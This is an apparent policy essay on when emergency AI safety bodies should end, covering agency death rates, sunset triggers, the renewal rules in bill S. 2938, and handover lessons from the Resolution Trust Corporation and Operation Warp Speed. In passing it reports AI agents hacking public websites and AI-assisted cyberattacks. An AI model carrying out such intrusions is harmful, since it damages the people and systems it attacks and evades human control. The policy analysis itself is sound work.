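Lewis also gives 27 deaths for Kaufman's study, but out of 421 agencies rather than 175. The extra 246 seem to be agencies that were created after 1923 and still existed in 1973, so none of them could have counted as a death. For his own study, Lewis gives a headline figure of 62 per cent, but his counts of 251 deaths among 426 agencies give 59 per cent. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, also gives 59 per cent.

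In Kaufman's data, 148 of 175 agencies survived 50 years. If a constant fraction *d* of agencies dies each year, then (1 − *d*)^50 = 148/175, or about 0.846. Taking the fiftieth root gives 1 − *d* = 0.9967, so *d* is about 0.0033, or roughly 0.3 per cent a year. Lewis counted each year of each agency's life as one observation, so his yearly rate is 251 deaths divided by 6,550 observations, or 3.8 per cent.

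Differences between the samples explain much of this more than tenfold gap. Kaufman's agencies had all survived until 1923, and many were probably past the age when agencies are most likely to die. He missed every agency that began after 1923 and died before 1973, including all the short-lived ones. He also looked only at agencies within executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Lewis measured each agency's lifespan from its creation, which is the right method for estimating how long a new body will last. However, he defined death fairly broadly, counting an agency as dead if it lost its name, location and old functions, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere.

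Other research supports Lewis. Glor (2013) found 33 published studies of how often organisations die, and 21 of them passed her screening. Organisations in the American federal government had the highest average death rate, although she had expected private companies to have it.

Neither Kaufman's study nor Lewis's covers OSRD, which began in 1941 and ended in 1947. It was created after Kaufman's first list and closed before his second, and Lewis included only agencies created later. Both studies also miss other emergency agencies created and closed during the Second World War. Lewis also left out purely advisory bodies, research institutions and small offices, which would exclude many AI bodies.

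Still, his results are useful for design. Agencies that their founders meant to be temporary had about 3.7 times the yearly risk of ending, other things being equal, though his data are consistent with anything from two to seven times. This doesn't prove that an end date works. His example of a temporary agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, was set up to clear away failed savings banks, a job that would have ended anyway. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

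The terminations also had a lot to do with politics. An agency's risk of termination rose by about 67 per cent under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. When unified control of Congress and the White House passed from one party to the other, the risk more than tripled. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk was highest about five years after an agency started. For a body founded in 2026, that would be 2031, well into the next presidency. Founders who leave out an end date are therefore leaving the decision to whoever holds power later, who may close the body for reasons unrelated to whether its work is done.

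Higgs and Lewis can both be right, because agencies close fairly often but their powers tend to remain. Lewis writes that when the government closes an agency, it usually transfers the functions. In 1995, for example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave its remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board.

### Reasons to keep it

The danger may be growing when the body is due to close. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from AISI. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the institute as believing, though it was "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months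 combined.

This evidence has limits. AISI has some interest in the survival of bodies like itself, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that Burnham gave no breakdown of the attack reports. Part of the increase could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Even so, the evidence makes it look reckless to assume automatically that the danger will pass. The analogy with OSRD is weakest here, because a war usually ends with a surrender or a treaty, and nothing comparable would mark the end of danger from AI.

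Evaluation skill also takes years to build. AISI has existed for about three years and spends about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million at its American counterpart, according to Mint. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier. The need to refresh them is a good argument against closing a testing team and relying on a dormant reserve, because after two years away from the newest models, testers' expertise will be in models that few people still use.

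A known end date can weaken a body while it is still open. AISI's access to models depends on voluntary cooperation, so companies weigh what they gain from it. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, secure access costs a company £3 million to arrange, and good relations and early warning of flaws are worth £250,000 a month to it. With two years left, cooperation is worth £6 million and the company agrees. With six months left, it is worth £1.5 million and the company has a reason to stall. Any body that relies on goodwill will have some version of this problem in its last months. Legal powers would help more than permanence, because inspectors could then demand access until the day the body closes. Companies may also wait out a supposedly permanent body, since agencies are often closed after elections.

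Many politicians and some developers now want lasting oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with statutory power to block unsafe models. The Commons committee wants a statutory regulator separate from AISI, with powers that include pausing high-risk training and prohibiting deployment (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single AI regulator. Australia's government proposed a new safety regulator on 10 November, and a parliamentary committee there has since recommended more money for the Australian AI Safety Institute (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026).

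The White House has been much less supportive. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines.

Most of these proposals are for a new regulator, and they don't require an emergency body to be permanent. Someone could accept everything Amodei and the Commons committee say about the danger and still want a joint body of officials and companies to close once the regulator opens. The argument for permanence is a strong reason to continue testing but a much weaker reason to keep the same organisation doing it. It does rule out closing that organisation before another can do the work.

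### A temporary body that prepares a permanent one

Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body, published in July 2026, takes a middle position. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing protocol had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the American market. This would let lawmakers write a tested procedure into law instead of guessing at one. The transition is the weak point, because the plan, as TechCentral reports it, has formalisation following "quickly" but sets no deadline, and it is unclear who would decide that the protocol worked. If formalisation never came, the voluntary stage would become permanent. Wheeler's objection that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard" would then apply.

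The Research Board for National Security is a cautionary example because its founders disagreed about whether it was a stopgap or likely to be the permanent arrangement.

Britain may be following a middle course without having planned one. AISI tests models and advises ministers while Parliament argues about a regulator. The government has also asked AISI to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The middle course could work well if someone decides which of AISI's tasks would move to a regulator. The Commons committee would have AISI supply technical evidence, ministers decide which risks are acceptable, and the regulator enforce the limits.

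The middle position is usually best when the danger is likely to last and no permanent organisation can yet do the work. But the founders should explicitly give the temporary body the job of preparing its successor and set a date for it to present the plan.

### A test for each function

Founders can turn these arguments into four questions and ask each one separately about evaluation, incident response and coordination. The questions come mainly from OSRD's experience and the studies of agencies, because too few AI bodies have closed to provide a test.

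1. What finding would show that the need has passed? The founders should write it down in advance. If they can't agree on one, they should assume that the need will last.
2. Does the work finish? Writing a common test does, but running it on each new model does not.
3. Could another organisation do the work now, with the necessary skill, access and legal power? If so, transfer it. If not, keep the function going and start preparing a successor.
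4. Which features are acceptable only in an emergency? Private meetings between rivals and officials on loan from the companies they test are likely candidates. These should end on the backstop date even if the function continues.

The need for evaluation will usually turn out to be permanent. It might end if several generations of new models showed no increase in dangerous abilities, which is far from the present situation. Some of the work could move to private testers. California recently enacted one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons would probably have to stay with a government. The emergency body can close once these successors have working access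 to the models, not just a promise of it.

Incident response includes both temporary and continuous work, which should be considered separately. A team formed to deal with one breach should disband when it has contained the breach and written its report. Receiving reports from developers is continuous work, and a gap of even a few weeks could leave a serious warning unread. The regulators that British MPs and the Australian government want could take over the reports, but they are still proposals. Until one of them opens, an emergency body that receives reports should keep doing so.

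Coordination is the function that should most often end. Its main products, such as a shared test or an agreed form of warning, can be finished, and it carries the greatest risk of collusion. Developers can still exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum.

It is harder to decide whether an agreement between rivals to slow down should end. If it expired while the companies were still racing, each would have a reason to speed up as the date approached. Yet a permanent private agreement to limit output would look much like a cartel. The better solution is for a public authority to take over deciding the pace, so that the companies' agreement can end. Amodei's November essay on legislation includes measures to manage the pace of frontier development, and California's proposals include a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Both would put the limit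 into law, so it would also apply to companies that never joined the agreement.

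## Setting the end date and the rules for extension

Once founders have decided which of a body's functions should end, they need a rule for when to end them. "When the emergency is over" is too vague, as OSRD's slow legal closure showed. The four main kinds of trigger are a fixed date, the completion of a task, a measured condition, and a review after which the body closes unless someone acts to keep it.

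| Trigger | Who declares it | How people can game it | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody needs to | Stalling until the date, or tying the extension to a bill that has to pass | The need is uncertain and founders want a decision by a known time |
| Completion of a task | Usually the body itself, by handing in the work | Delaying the last piece of work, or adding new tasks | The job is one report, one shared test or one breach |
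| Measured condition | Whoever keeps the figures | Changing what counts, or influencing the figures | The workload follows a number that outsiders can check |
| Review with closure as the default | A reviewer reports, then a legislature or minister decides | Picking a friendly reviewer, or renewing many bodies at once | The need may last, but this body may not be the right one to meet it |

With a fixed end date, nobody has to decide whether the danger has passed. Fixed dates are common in AI policy for that reason. A draft federal law of June 2026, for example, would have overridden state AI rules for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the date is a guess, and opponents of the arrangement know how long they have to wait for it to end.

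A completion trigger avoids the need to guess an end date, but it often lets the body decide when it has finished. The 9/11 Commission's members had good reason to deliver their report because they had other careers and the public was waiting. A salaried testing team has less reason to call its test suite complete. Founders can reduce this problem by having someone outside the body accept the work.

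Completion triggers can also depend on a task that someone else must complete. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A president could end the pause by opening a token agency or prolong it by leaving the agency's posts empty. Such a rule should specify whether "exists" means that a law has passed, that a director has taken office or that the agency is testing models.

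If a body closes after its review unless it is renewed, it has a fixed end date with an inquiry beforehand. The default matters a great deal. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave the House of Commons a vote every six months on its temporary powers, but the powers continued unless MPs voted them down. MPs never did, and the first vote was 330 to 24 in favour of keeping them. Ministers dropped some powers early, and most of the others ended in March 2022 because the act also had a two-year limit.

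### Why a condition needs a backstop date

The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, an office that audited American spending on rebuilding the country, had an end date tied to a measured condition. Under its statute, as Congress had amended it by September 2010, the office would close 180 days after unspent reconstruction money fell below $250 million. Before the office closed, the inspector general had to prepare a final forensic audit of all the reconstruction money.

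This formula is sensible because auditors have less to do as the money runs out, government accounts show the balance, and the 180 days give the office time to close. But Congress took three attempts to reach it. A defence law of October 2006 set a closing date of 1 October 2007. Two months later, the *Iraq Reconstruction Accountability Act of 2006* (U.S. Congress, 2006) replaced the date with a rule that the office would close ten months after the government had spent 80 per cent of the main reconstruction fund. The same act counted all reconstruction money for the 2006 fiscal year as part of that fund, whatever its label. In January 2008 Congress adopted the $250 million formula and widened the count to include other money, such as funding for the Iraqi security forces.

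Adding unspent money to the count postpones the closing date. The inspector general's final report is dated September 2013, nearly six years after the first closing date. Congress probably did the right thing in this case, because the auditors had more spending to watch. But redefining a term while leaving the condition in place would work just as well to extend a body that had nothing left to do.

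The formula had no backstop date, so new appropriations could have kept the office open indefinitely. The agencies the office audited also controlled how fast the balance fell. The termination clause named nobody to certify that the balance had fallen below the threshold, which could have led to a dispute about whether the office was still legally open.

An AI body would find it harder to choose a number. Suppose it closed once three successive generations of models had shown no increase in their ability to help with biological weapons. Developers could affect the result by submitting models late, and testers could affect it by writing harder or easier questions. The measure could also stop working. METR, a non-profit research group, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. It reported in May 2026 that readings above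 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If founders had tied a body's closure to a reading of 40 hours, nobody could now say with confidence whether a model had reached it.

A backstop date deals with all of these failures, because the body ends on that date even if the condition is unmet, disputed or impossible to measure. The provision should end the body on the *earlier* of the date and the meeting of the condition. Under "the later of", the date would set a minimum term and the body would have no maximum term.

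A backstop date could close a testing body while models are becoming more dangerous, so it should leave time to prepare a successor. But having no backstop can be just as unsafe if everyone assumes the body will continue and nobody prepares a replacement.

### The seven-year term in S. 2938

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Congress, 2025) on 29 September 2025. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million a day.

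The bill would end the programme seven years after enactment "unless renewed by Congress". Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, including recommendations on standards, licensing and any new office or agency. The secretary would then update the plan at least once a year. Hawley said the testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The bill is close to the middle course of a temporary body that prepares a permanent one, and the early deadline for the plan is the bill's best feature.

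The department would have up to 90 days to set up the programme, so the first plan might rest on only 270 days of testing. Congress would then have about six years to act on the plan. The programme itself would run for about six years and nine months, since the seven years count from enactment.

The timetable is too loose at the end of the programme. If the secretary sent the first plan on the last permitted day and updated it once a year, the final update would reach Congress within a week of the programme's closure. Requiring a final plan a year before closure would fix this with little extra work.

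The sunset clause also covers too little. It ends "the program", but the developers' duty to participate and the ban on releasing systems without doing so are in a separate section with no end date. Read literally, the law would require developers to join a programme that no longer existed and forbid them to release anything until they did. A court would probably avoid that result, but a sentence ending the duties along with the programme would be safer. The bill also has no rule for what the department should do with the code and weights it collected.

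The words "unless renewed by Congress" have little legal effect, because Congress can always pass a law to extend a programme. They set no limit on the number or length of renewals and require no review before a renewal. A later Congress could extend the programme for another seven years in one line of a spending bill.

S. 2938 is not law. Its latest action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Marsha Blackburn, a member of that committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported in September that the sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote after AI agents had hacked into public websites. It also reported that the House speaker had signalled no action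 on AI before the election recess.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bill if it has not passed by then. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) still predicts difficulty, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. The bill's text is therefore more useful now as a model for drafting than as a forecast of what the Energy Department will do.

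### The two-year default for advisory committees

Many American advisory committees have a much shorter default term of two years, which might also apply to the Super Intelligence Force. Under the U.S. Code, each renewal can last only two more years, and a renewed committee must file a new charter before it can do anything else. Congress can set a different duration by law for committees it creates.

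On paper this is stricter than S. 2938, but presidents renew committees in batches. In September 2023, a single order by President Biden continued 37 committees for two years. The notes to the code list more than two dozen such orders since 1975. Biden's order renewed the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that President Reagan had set up 41 years earlier, in 1982. That committee resembles a joint AI body fairly closely.

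Presidents sometimes close committees, and the code's notes list four orders between 1977 and 1982 that did so. But in 1993 President Clinton apparently thought the two-year rule had not removed enough committees. He ordered each department to abolish at least a third of the advisory committees that no statute required, and to send the budget office a detailed justification for any it wanted to keep. If officials had checked at each two-year renewal whether the committee was still useful, he would have had much less to cut.

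The length of a term therefore matters less than who can renew it and how much work renewal takes. One signature can renew dozens of committees with two-year terms, whereas extending S. 2938's seven-year programme would require Congress to pass a new law, and the bill might never get a vote.

### How much AI changes within a term

Another way to judge a term is by how much AI might change before it ends. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the length of task that AI systems can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found a doubling time of 4.2 months at an 80 per cent success rate. The table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a 50 per cent success rate, gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period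 since 2019.

To convert a term into doublings, divide its length by the doubling time.

| Length of term | Doublings at 89 days | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 year | 4.1 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 8.2 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 3 years | 12.3 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 7 years | 28.7 | 21 | 13.0 |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double about once in the 120 days the Super Intelligence Force has for its report. It would double six times in an advisory committee's two years, a 64-fold increase, and 21 times in the seven years in S. 2938, which would multiply it by about two million.

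The two-year figure is a reasonable warning, but the seven-year one is not a sound basis for planning. After 21 doublings, a system that can do a 16-hour task today would do tasks of about 34 million hours, or nearly 17,000 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. No test is that long, and it isn't clear what such a task would be.

Small differences in the doubling time also become enormous over seven years. Task length would increase about 8,000-fold if it doubled every 196 days, and more than 400 million-fold if it doubled every 89 days. Both rates come from the same METR table and differ only in the years they cover. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow the trend, and AI systems that do more of the research could speed it up. Task length is only a rough guide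 to danger, because a model can become much better at long programming jobs without becoming much better at biology.

Even the slowest of these rates is fast enough to make a body's original scope (the models, companies and dangers it covers) out of date before its term ends. Founders should therefore set the body's lifetime in years but review its scope at least once a year, since at the four-month rate a year brings three doublings, or an eightfold increase. An extra review should follow any serious incident, or any model that does far better than its predecessors on a test of dangerous capabilities.

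A review also needs someone with the power to act on it, which S. 2938 doesn't adequately provide. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the programme would have no power over them until Congress acted. Letting the body set its own scope, however, would encourage it to keep finding new purposes. A reasonable compromise would let the secretary adjust technical thresholds within limits set by the statute, but require a new vote in Congress to cover any new kind of danger or company.

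The body's term should be longer than the interval between scope reviews. The department would need up to 90 days to set up the programme in S. 2938, and a body that had to justify its existence every four months would have little time for other work.

### What happens when a sunset date arrives

American states have the most experience with regular sunset reviews. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed by 1981. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) found that about a dozen of the 36 had since repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of legislators' and staff time and seldom closed important agencies. Kearney concluded that sunset was more useful for making legislators examine and improve agencies than for ending them.

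Texas kept its sunset law and takes it more seriously than most states. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, reviews most agencies about every 12 years. An agency ends unless the legislature passes a law to continue it. By the commission's count, Texas has abolished more than 90 agencies since 1977, though another agency took over the work in roughly half the cases. Closure is still the exception, since around 130 agencies are subject to review and most have been reviewed several times. An agency that is not renewed gets up to a year to finish its business, which any AI body would also need.

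Texas also shows how a sunset date can give someone a bargaining chip. In 2017 the legislature's regular session ended without a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and four smaller boards. Almost nobody wanted to stop licensing doctors, but Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had held back the bill to force a special session on other subjects, including a proposed law on which toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session and the boards survived. A sunset on an AI testing body would give the same opportunity to anyone who could block its renewal.

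The USA PATRIOT Act shows how emergency powers can outlast their original end date. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two, on roving wiretaps and access to business records, kept expiry dates, and Congress extended them nine times, for periods ranging from weeks to about four years. One extension came a day or so late, in June 2015, when Congress also ended the government's bulk collection of telephone records under the business-records provision.

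Both provisions finally lapsed in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on terms and Congress was also dealing with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. No review had found the provisions unnecessary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly lapsed in 2025 because of a wider budget dispute.

The PATRIOT Act supports sceptics and defenders of sunsets about equally. Sceptics can point out that 14 provisions became permanent after little more than four years, but defenders can reply that in 2015 an approaching sunset forced Congress to vote on a programme that many members had come to dislike. The programme had become public only because Edward Snowden leaked documents about it in 2013, so the sunset worked partly because legislators had new information. An AI body that keeps its test results secret should at least publish enough for outsiders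 to judge whether it deserves another term.

Jacob Gersen made the best general case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). They are often easier to pass than permanent laws but take more effort to maintain, because they must be renewed. This gives later legislators more influence, and they will know more than those who acted first. Gersen thought temporary laws were particularly suitable for newly recognised risks, where the first response is likely to contain mistakes. AI fits this description well. The argument is weaker if the same companies dominate every renewal. Rebecca Kysar, writing about temporary tax breaks, argued that renewals give legislators a regular opportunity to extract money from the beneficiaries.

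### The arithmetic of renewal

The effect of repeated renewal is easy to calculate. Suppose that a body always serves its first term and that each later renewal passes with probability *p*, independently of the others. It serves a second term with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of terms is

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

The body lasts two terms on average if *p* is 0.5 and ten if *p* is 0.9. In the second case the median is seven terms, because a few bodies that last a very long time raise the average.

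If a body has two-year terms, a renewal rate of nine in ten gives it an expected life of 20 years and a yearly risk of closure of about 5 per cent, because 0.95 squared is roughly 0.9. The yearly closure rate Lewis found for federal agencies, most of which had no sunset, was 3.8 per cent. So a two-year sunset that the authorities almost always renew may make a body only slightly more likely to close than an ordinary agency. With seven-year terms and the same renewal rate, the expected life is 70 years.

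A short term that is easy to renew can be a much weaker limit than a long term that is hard to renew. To illustrate with invented probabilities, if presidents renewed a committee's two-year term by signature 95 per cent of the time, the committee would last an expected 40 years. If Congress renewed a programme's seven-year term by statute only half the time, the programme would last an expected 14 years.

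The assumption that renewals are independent is certainly wrong. Renewals may get easier as a body gains staff and allies, or much harder after an election brings in a new party. The two PATRIOT Act provisions had ten terms in all, which is the average for *p* = 0.9, but that is a coincidence, and one case can't establish the rate. The formula is still useful because it shows how quickly a temporary body's expected lifespan grows as renewal becomes routine.

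### Rules that limit extension

Founders can use four rules to make renewal less automatic. The table shows their effect on a body with a two-year first term and a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time. The first two rules lower that chance, and the reduced chances are guesses.

| Rule | Assumption | Expected life | Longest possible life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | *p* = 0.9 | 20 years | No limit |
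| Independent review | *p* falls to 0.8 | 10 years | No limit |
| Supermajority | *p* falls to 0.6 | 5 years | No limit |
| Each term half as long as the last | *p* stays at 0.9 | 3.6 years | Just under 4 years |
| At most two extensions | *p* stays at 0.9 | 5.4 years | 6 years |

An independent review has someone other than the body's leaders examine the case for keeping it. A national audit office could do this, with help from technical experts, but many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, the body itself or groups that hope to win contracts from it. The reviewers would also need clearance to see secret test results. Their report should return to the questions the founders asked about each function. It should be public at least three months before the decision, because a later report would leave the decision-makers no time to do anything except renew.

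A supermajority rule is more demanding, but how firmly it binds depends heavily on the kind of body. An industry-funded organisation can put the rule in its bylaws, which bind the members until they change them. A legislature usually can't bind its successors, so a later Congress could repeal a two-thirds requirement or pass an extension that overrode it. The US Senate already needs 60 of its 100 votes to pass most legislation, as Solender notes, so renewing S. 2938's programme would be hard even without a special rule. The greater danger is that a minority could close a useful body, as any two of six companies could if continuing a joint body took five votes, or demand something unrelated in return for its votes, as happened in Texas with a simple majority rule.

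Making each term shorter than the last can suit a body whose remaining work is shrinking, such as an incident team that has contained a breach but still has claims and reports to finish. If each term is half as long as the one before, the total stays below twice the first term, however many times the body is renewed. Shorter successive terms suit model testing poorly, because a team with six months left will struggle to recruit, and developers may decide that giving it access is no longer worth the trouble.

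A cap on extensions is the simplest of these rules and probably the best for most AI bodies. It doesn't depend on guessing how reviewers or legislators will behave, and it sets a date by which a successor has to be ready. A later legislature could remove the cap, but only openly, and officials could not remove it themselves. For an executive task force, however, the president or minister who wrote the cap can usually delete it, so it is little more than a public promise unless it is in a statute.

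A cap on extensions works well with independent review. The responsible minister or agency head could extend the body twice, each time only after an independent review is published, and any further extension would need new legislation. Requiring a supermajority vote to extend is best reserved for industry bodies, whose members can write rules that bind them.

The backstop date might fall during a serious incident, when closing the response team would be foolish. An exception written in advance could allow an extension of up to 90 days, limited to the staff and powers needed for that incident. It should be available only once. Short extensions are easy to approve because they seem minor, and Congress used them repeatedly for the PATRIOT Act for that reason.

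## Handing functions to successors

A backstop date is safe only if another organisation can do the work by then. Founders can prepare for it in eight steps:

1. List every function, down to individual tasks, contracts and computer systems.
2. Mark each one to stop, transfer or keep as a dormant reserve.
3. Name a receiving organisation for each transfer.
4. Give that organisation the legal authority to do the work.
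5. Give it enough money, including a reserve for surprises.
6. Run the old and new teams in parallel.
7. Test the successor on realistic work.
8. Close the old body.

This procedure draws mainly on two American handovers, those of a savings-bank clean-up agency in 1995 and a vaccine programme in 2021, so applying it to AI is an argument from analogy. Britain's AI Security Institute changed departments in 2026, but it moved as a single unit, so its move offers little evidence on how to divide a body's work among several successors.

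### Listing and sorting the functions

Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) in August 1989 to close or sell failed savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgage lending, and to sell their assets. It dealt with 747 associations, which held about $465 billion in assets. The founding law set a closing date of 31 December 1996 and assigned whatever remained to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the permanent agency that insures bank deposits. In December 1993 Congress brought the date forward by a year in the *Resolution Trust Corporation Completion Act*, which also ordered the two agencies to set up a joint transition task force.

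The task force started in February 1994, 22 months before the closure, with two senior officials from each agency. It divided the work into 28 functional areas and formed 15 joint groups to review them, according to *The Statutory Transition of the Remaining Operations of the Resolution Trust Corporation*, the FDIC chairman's testimony to the Senate (Helfer, 1995). The groups examined 76 differences in how the agencies operated and recommended that the FDIC adopt the RTC's practice in 50 cases. They also sorted the RTC's 63 computer systems, and the Thrift Depositor Protection Oversight Board (1996), which supervised the RTC, gave the results in its last joint annual report with the agency.

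| Decision | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer for the FDIC's general use | 19 | Tracking of audits |
| Transfer until the RTC's old work is finished | 22 | Tracking of creditors' claims |
| Run beside the FDIC's own system until a study is complete | 8 | General ledger |
| Stop | 14 | Systems that duplicated one the FDIC already had |

An AI body should sort its work in similar detail. "Evaluation" covers the software that runs the tests, the secret test questions, the computers, the contracts with outside experts and the telephone numbers of the people at each developer who can arrange access. Some of these may need to go to different successors. The RTC's second category, a transfer that lasts only until the old work is finished, is also useful for AI. A regulator might take over a database of incident reports only until it has closed the open cases.

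Staff from both organisations should do the sorting together. The old body's staff know the work best but have a reason to call all of it essential, while the successor's staff will tend to prefer their own methods. In *Resolution Trust Corporation*, testimony for Congress's audit office six months before the closure, Gianni (1995) said that the task force's process was well designed and had no known major gaps, but many decisions were still open at that point. The Oversight Board later judged that the two agencies had carried out the transition well, though it had supervised one of them.

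The RTC's handover was also easier than most AI handovers would be. The FDIC had managed the RTC until February 1992, so FDIC officials already understood much of the work. The RTC's task was shrinking as it sold its assets, whereas a model-testing team's workload will probably have grown by the time it closes.

### Authority and money

Despite so much preparation, Congress made no provision for transferring the RTC's regulations when it gave the FDIC the RTC's remaining assets and liabilities, as the two agencies explained in a joint notice. The FDIC (1995) announced in the last week of the year that its own regulations would generally apply instead.

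That worked because the FDIC had been regulating banks for decades and already had rules it could apply, whereas a new AI regulator might have none. If the emergency body's rules required developers to report breaches within a day and those rules lapsed, the successor would inherit a reporting channel that nobody had to use. The founding law should therefore keep the old rules in force until the successor replaces them. Where the body relies on voluntary agreements, each agreement should name the successor or allow the government to choose one.

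The successor also needs money to finish the old body's work. Helfer expected the RTC to leave the FDIC about 300 open receiverships (failed lenders whose affairs were still unsettled), 700 active contracts worth about $700 million and 1,400 completed contracts that needed closing out. She also expected $8 billion to $10 billion in unsold assets. The RTC ultimately left $7.7 billion, less than 2 per cent of all the assets it had handled, but these included polluted land and other property that was hard to sell.

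In October 1995 the Oversight Board released $556 million to cover losses and contingencies after the closure. A joint group from the two agencies had estimated the cost under several forecasts, and the board used the "very pessimistic" one, as the group advised. Helfer did not want the FDIC to have to ask Congress for more money each year, and anything it didn't spend would go back to the Treasury. The successor to an AI safety body could use the same arrangement, because a legislature can more easily approve a generous reserve if unspent money is returned.

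The Oversight Board noted that closing the RTC a year early left the FDIC with more of the work than planned. The RTC had about 5,200 staff in April 1995, down from a peak of 8,500 in early 1992. About 1,300 permanent employees had a right to jobs at the FDIC, and about 900 others had already moved there. Most of the rest were on temporary appointments. According to American Banker's *1,000 Join in Celebrating 'Mission Accomplished' That Leaves 500*, nearly 1,000 employees attended a "Sunset Celebration" in December 1995, and about half of them were about to lose their jobs.

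After the RTC closed, the Oversight Board kept its offices open for about six months to finish the reports that the law required, with a budget of up to $3.7 million for the nine months to June 1996. The board was then to continue without those offices and oversee the company that had borrowed money for the RTC. The last of that company's bonds would mature in about 2030.

### Running the two teams in parallel

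Operation Warp Speed had much less time to prepare its handover. The US government created it in spring 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, and put the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) jointly in charge. The programme invested more than $30 billion, according to Rappler's *Congressional watchdog warns health agency unprepared*. The partnership was first due to end in January 2021, but the departments extended it to May and then to the end of the year. Under an April 2021 agreement, HHS would take over everything by 31 December.

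*COVID-19* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the transition that followed. In July the departments set up a transition team and divided the work into nine areas. The Defense Department had 76 officials assigned to the partnership that September, while hundreds of HHS officials had worked on it at some point. By mid-October staff had begun "left-seat, right-seat" training, in which defense officials led the work for about a month while training their HHS counterparts, then assisted while HHS officials led.

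Working alongside a successor is a good way to transfer knowledge that nobody has written down. An AI testing team could lead the evaluation of one new model while its successor assists, then swap roles for the next. This requires at least two suitable models during the handover, so a body that tests only a few models a year would need to start early.

GAO was much less satisfied with how officials decided that HHS was ready. HHS already supported two of the nine areas, which left seven to transfer. The departments could show specific milestones, such as handing over reconciled financial records, for only two of the seven. For the other five, a senior official had approved the transfer, but the paperwork didn't identify the milestones or show how HHS had met them. HHS had also found staff shortages in four areas but had not adopted a plan to fix them.

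The handover went worst in supply, production and distribution. On 1 December, with a month to go, none of these responsibilities had moved to HHS, which was still waiting for contractors. GAO's review of the transition documents indicated that defense personnel would continue this work after the partnership ended. The Defense Department also agreed to keep buying vaccines and supplies for HHS until at least September 2023.

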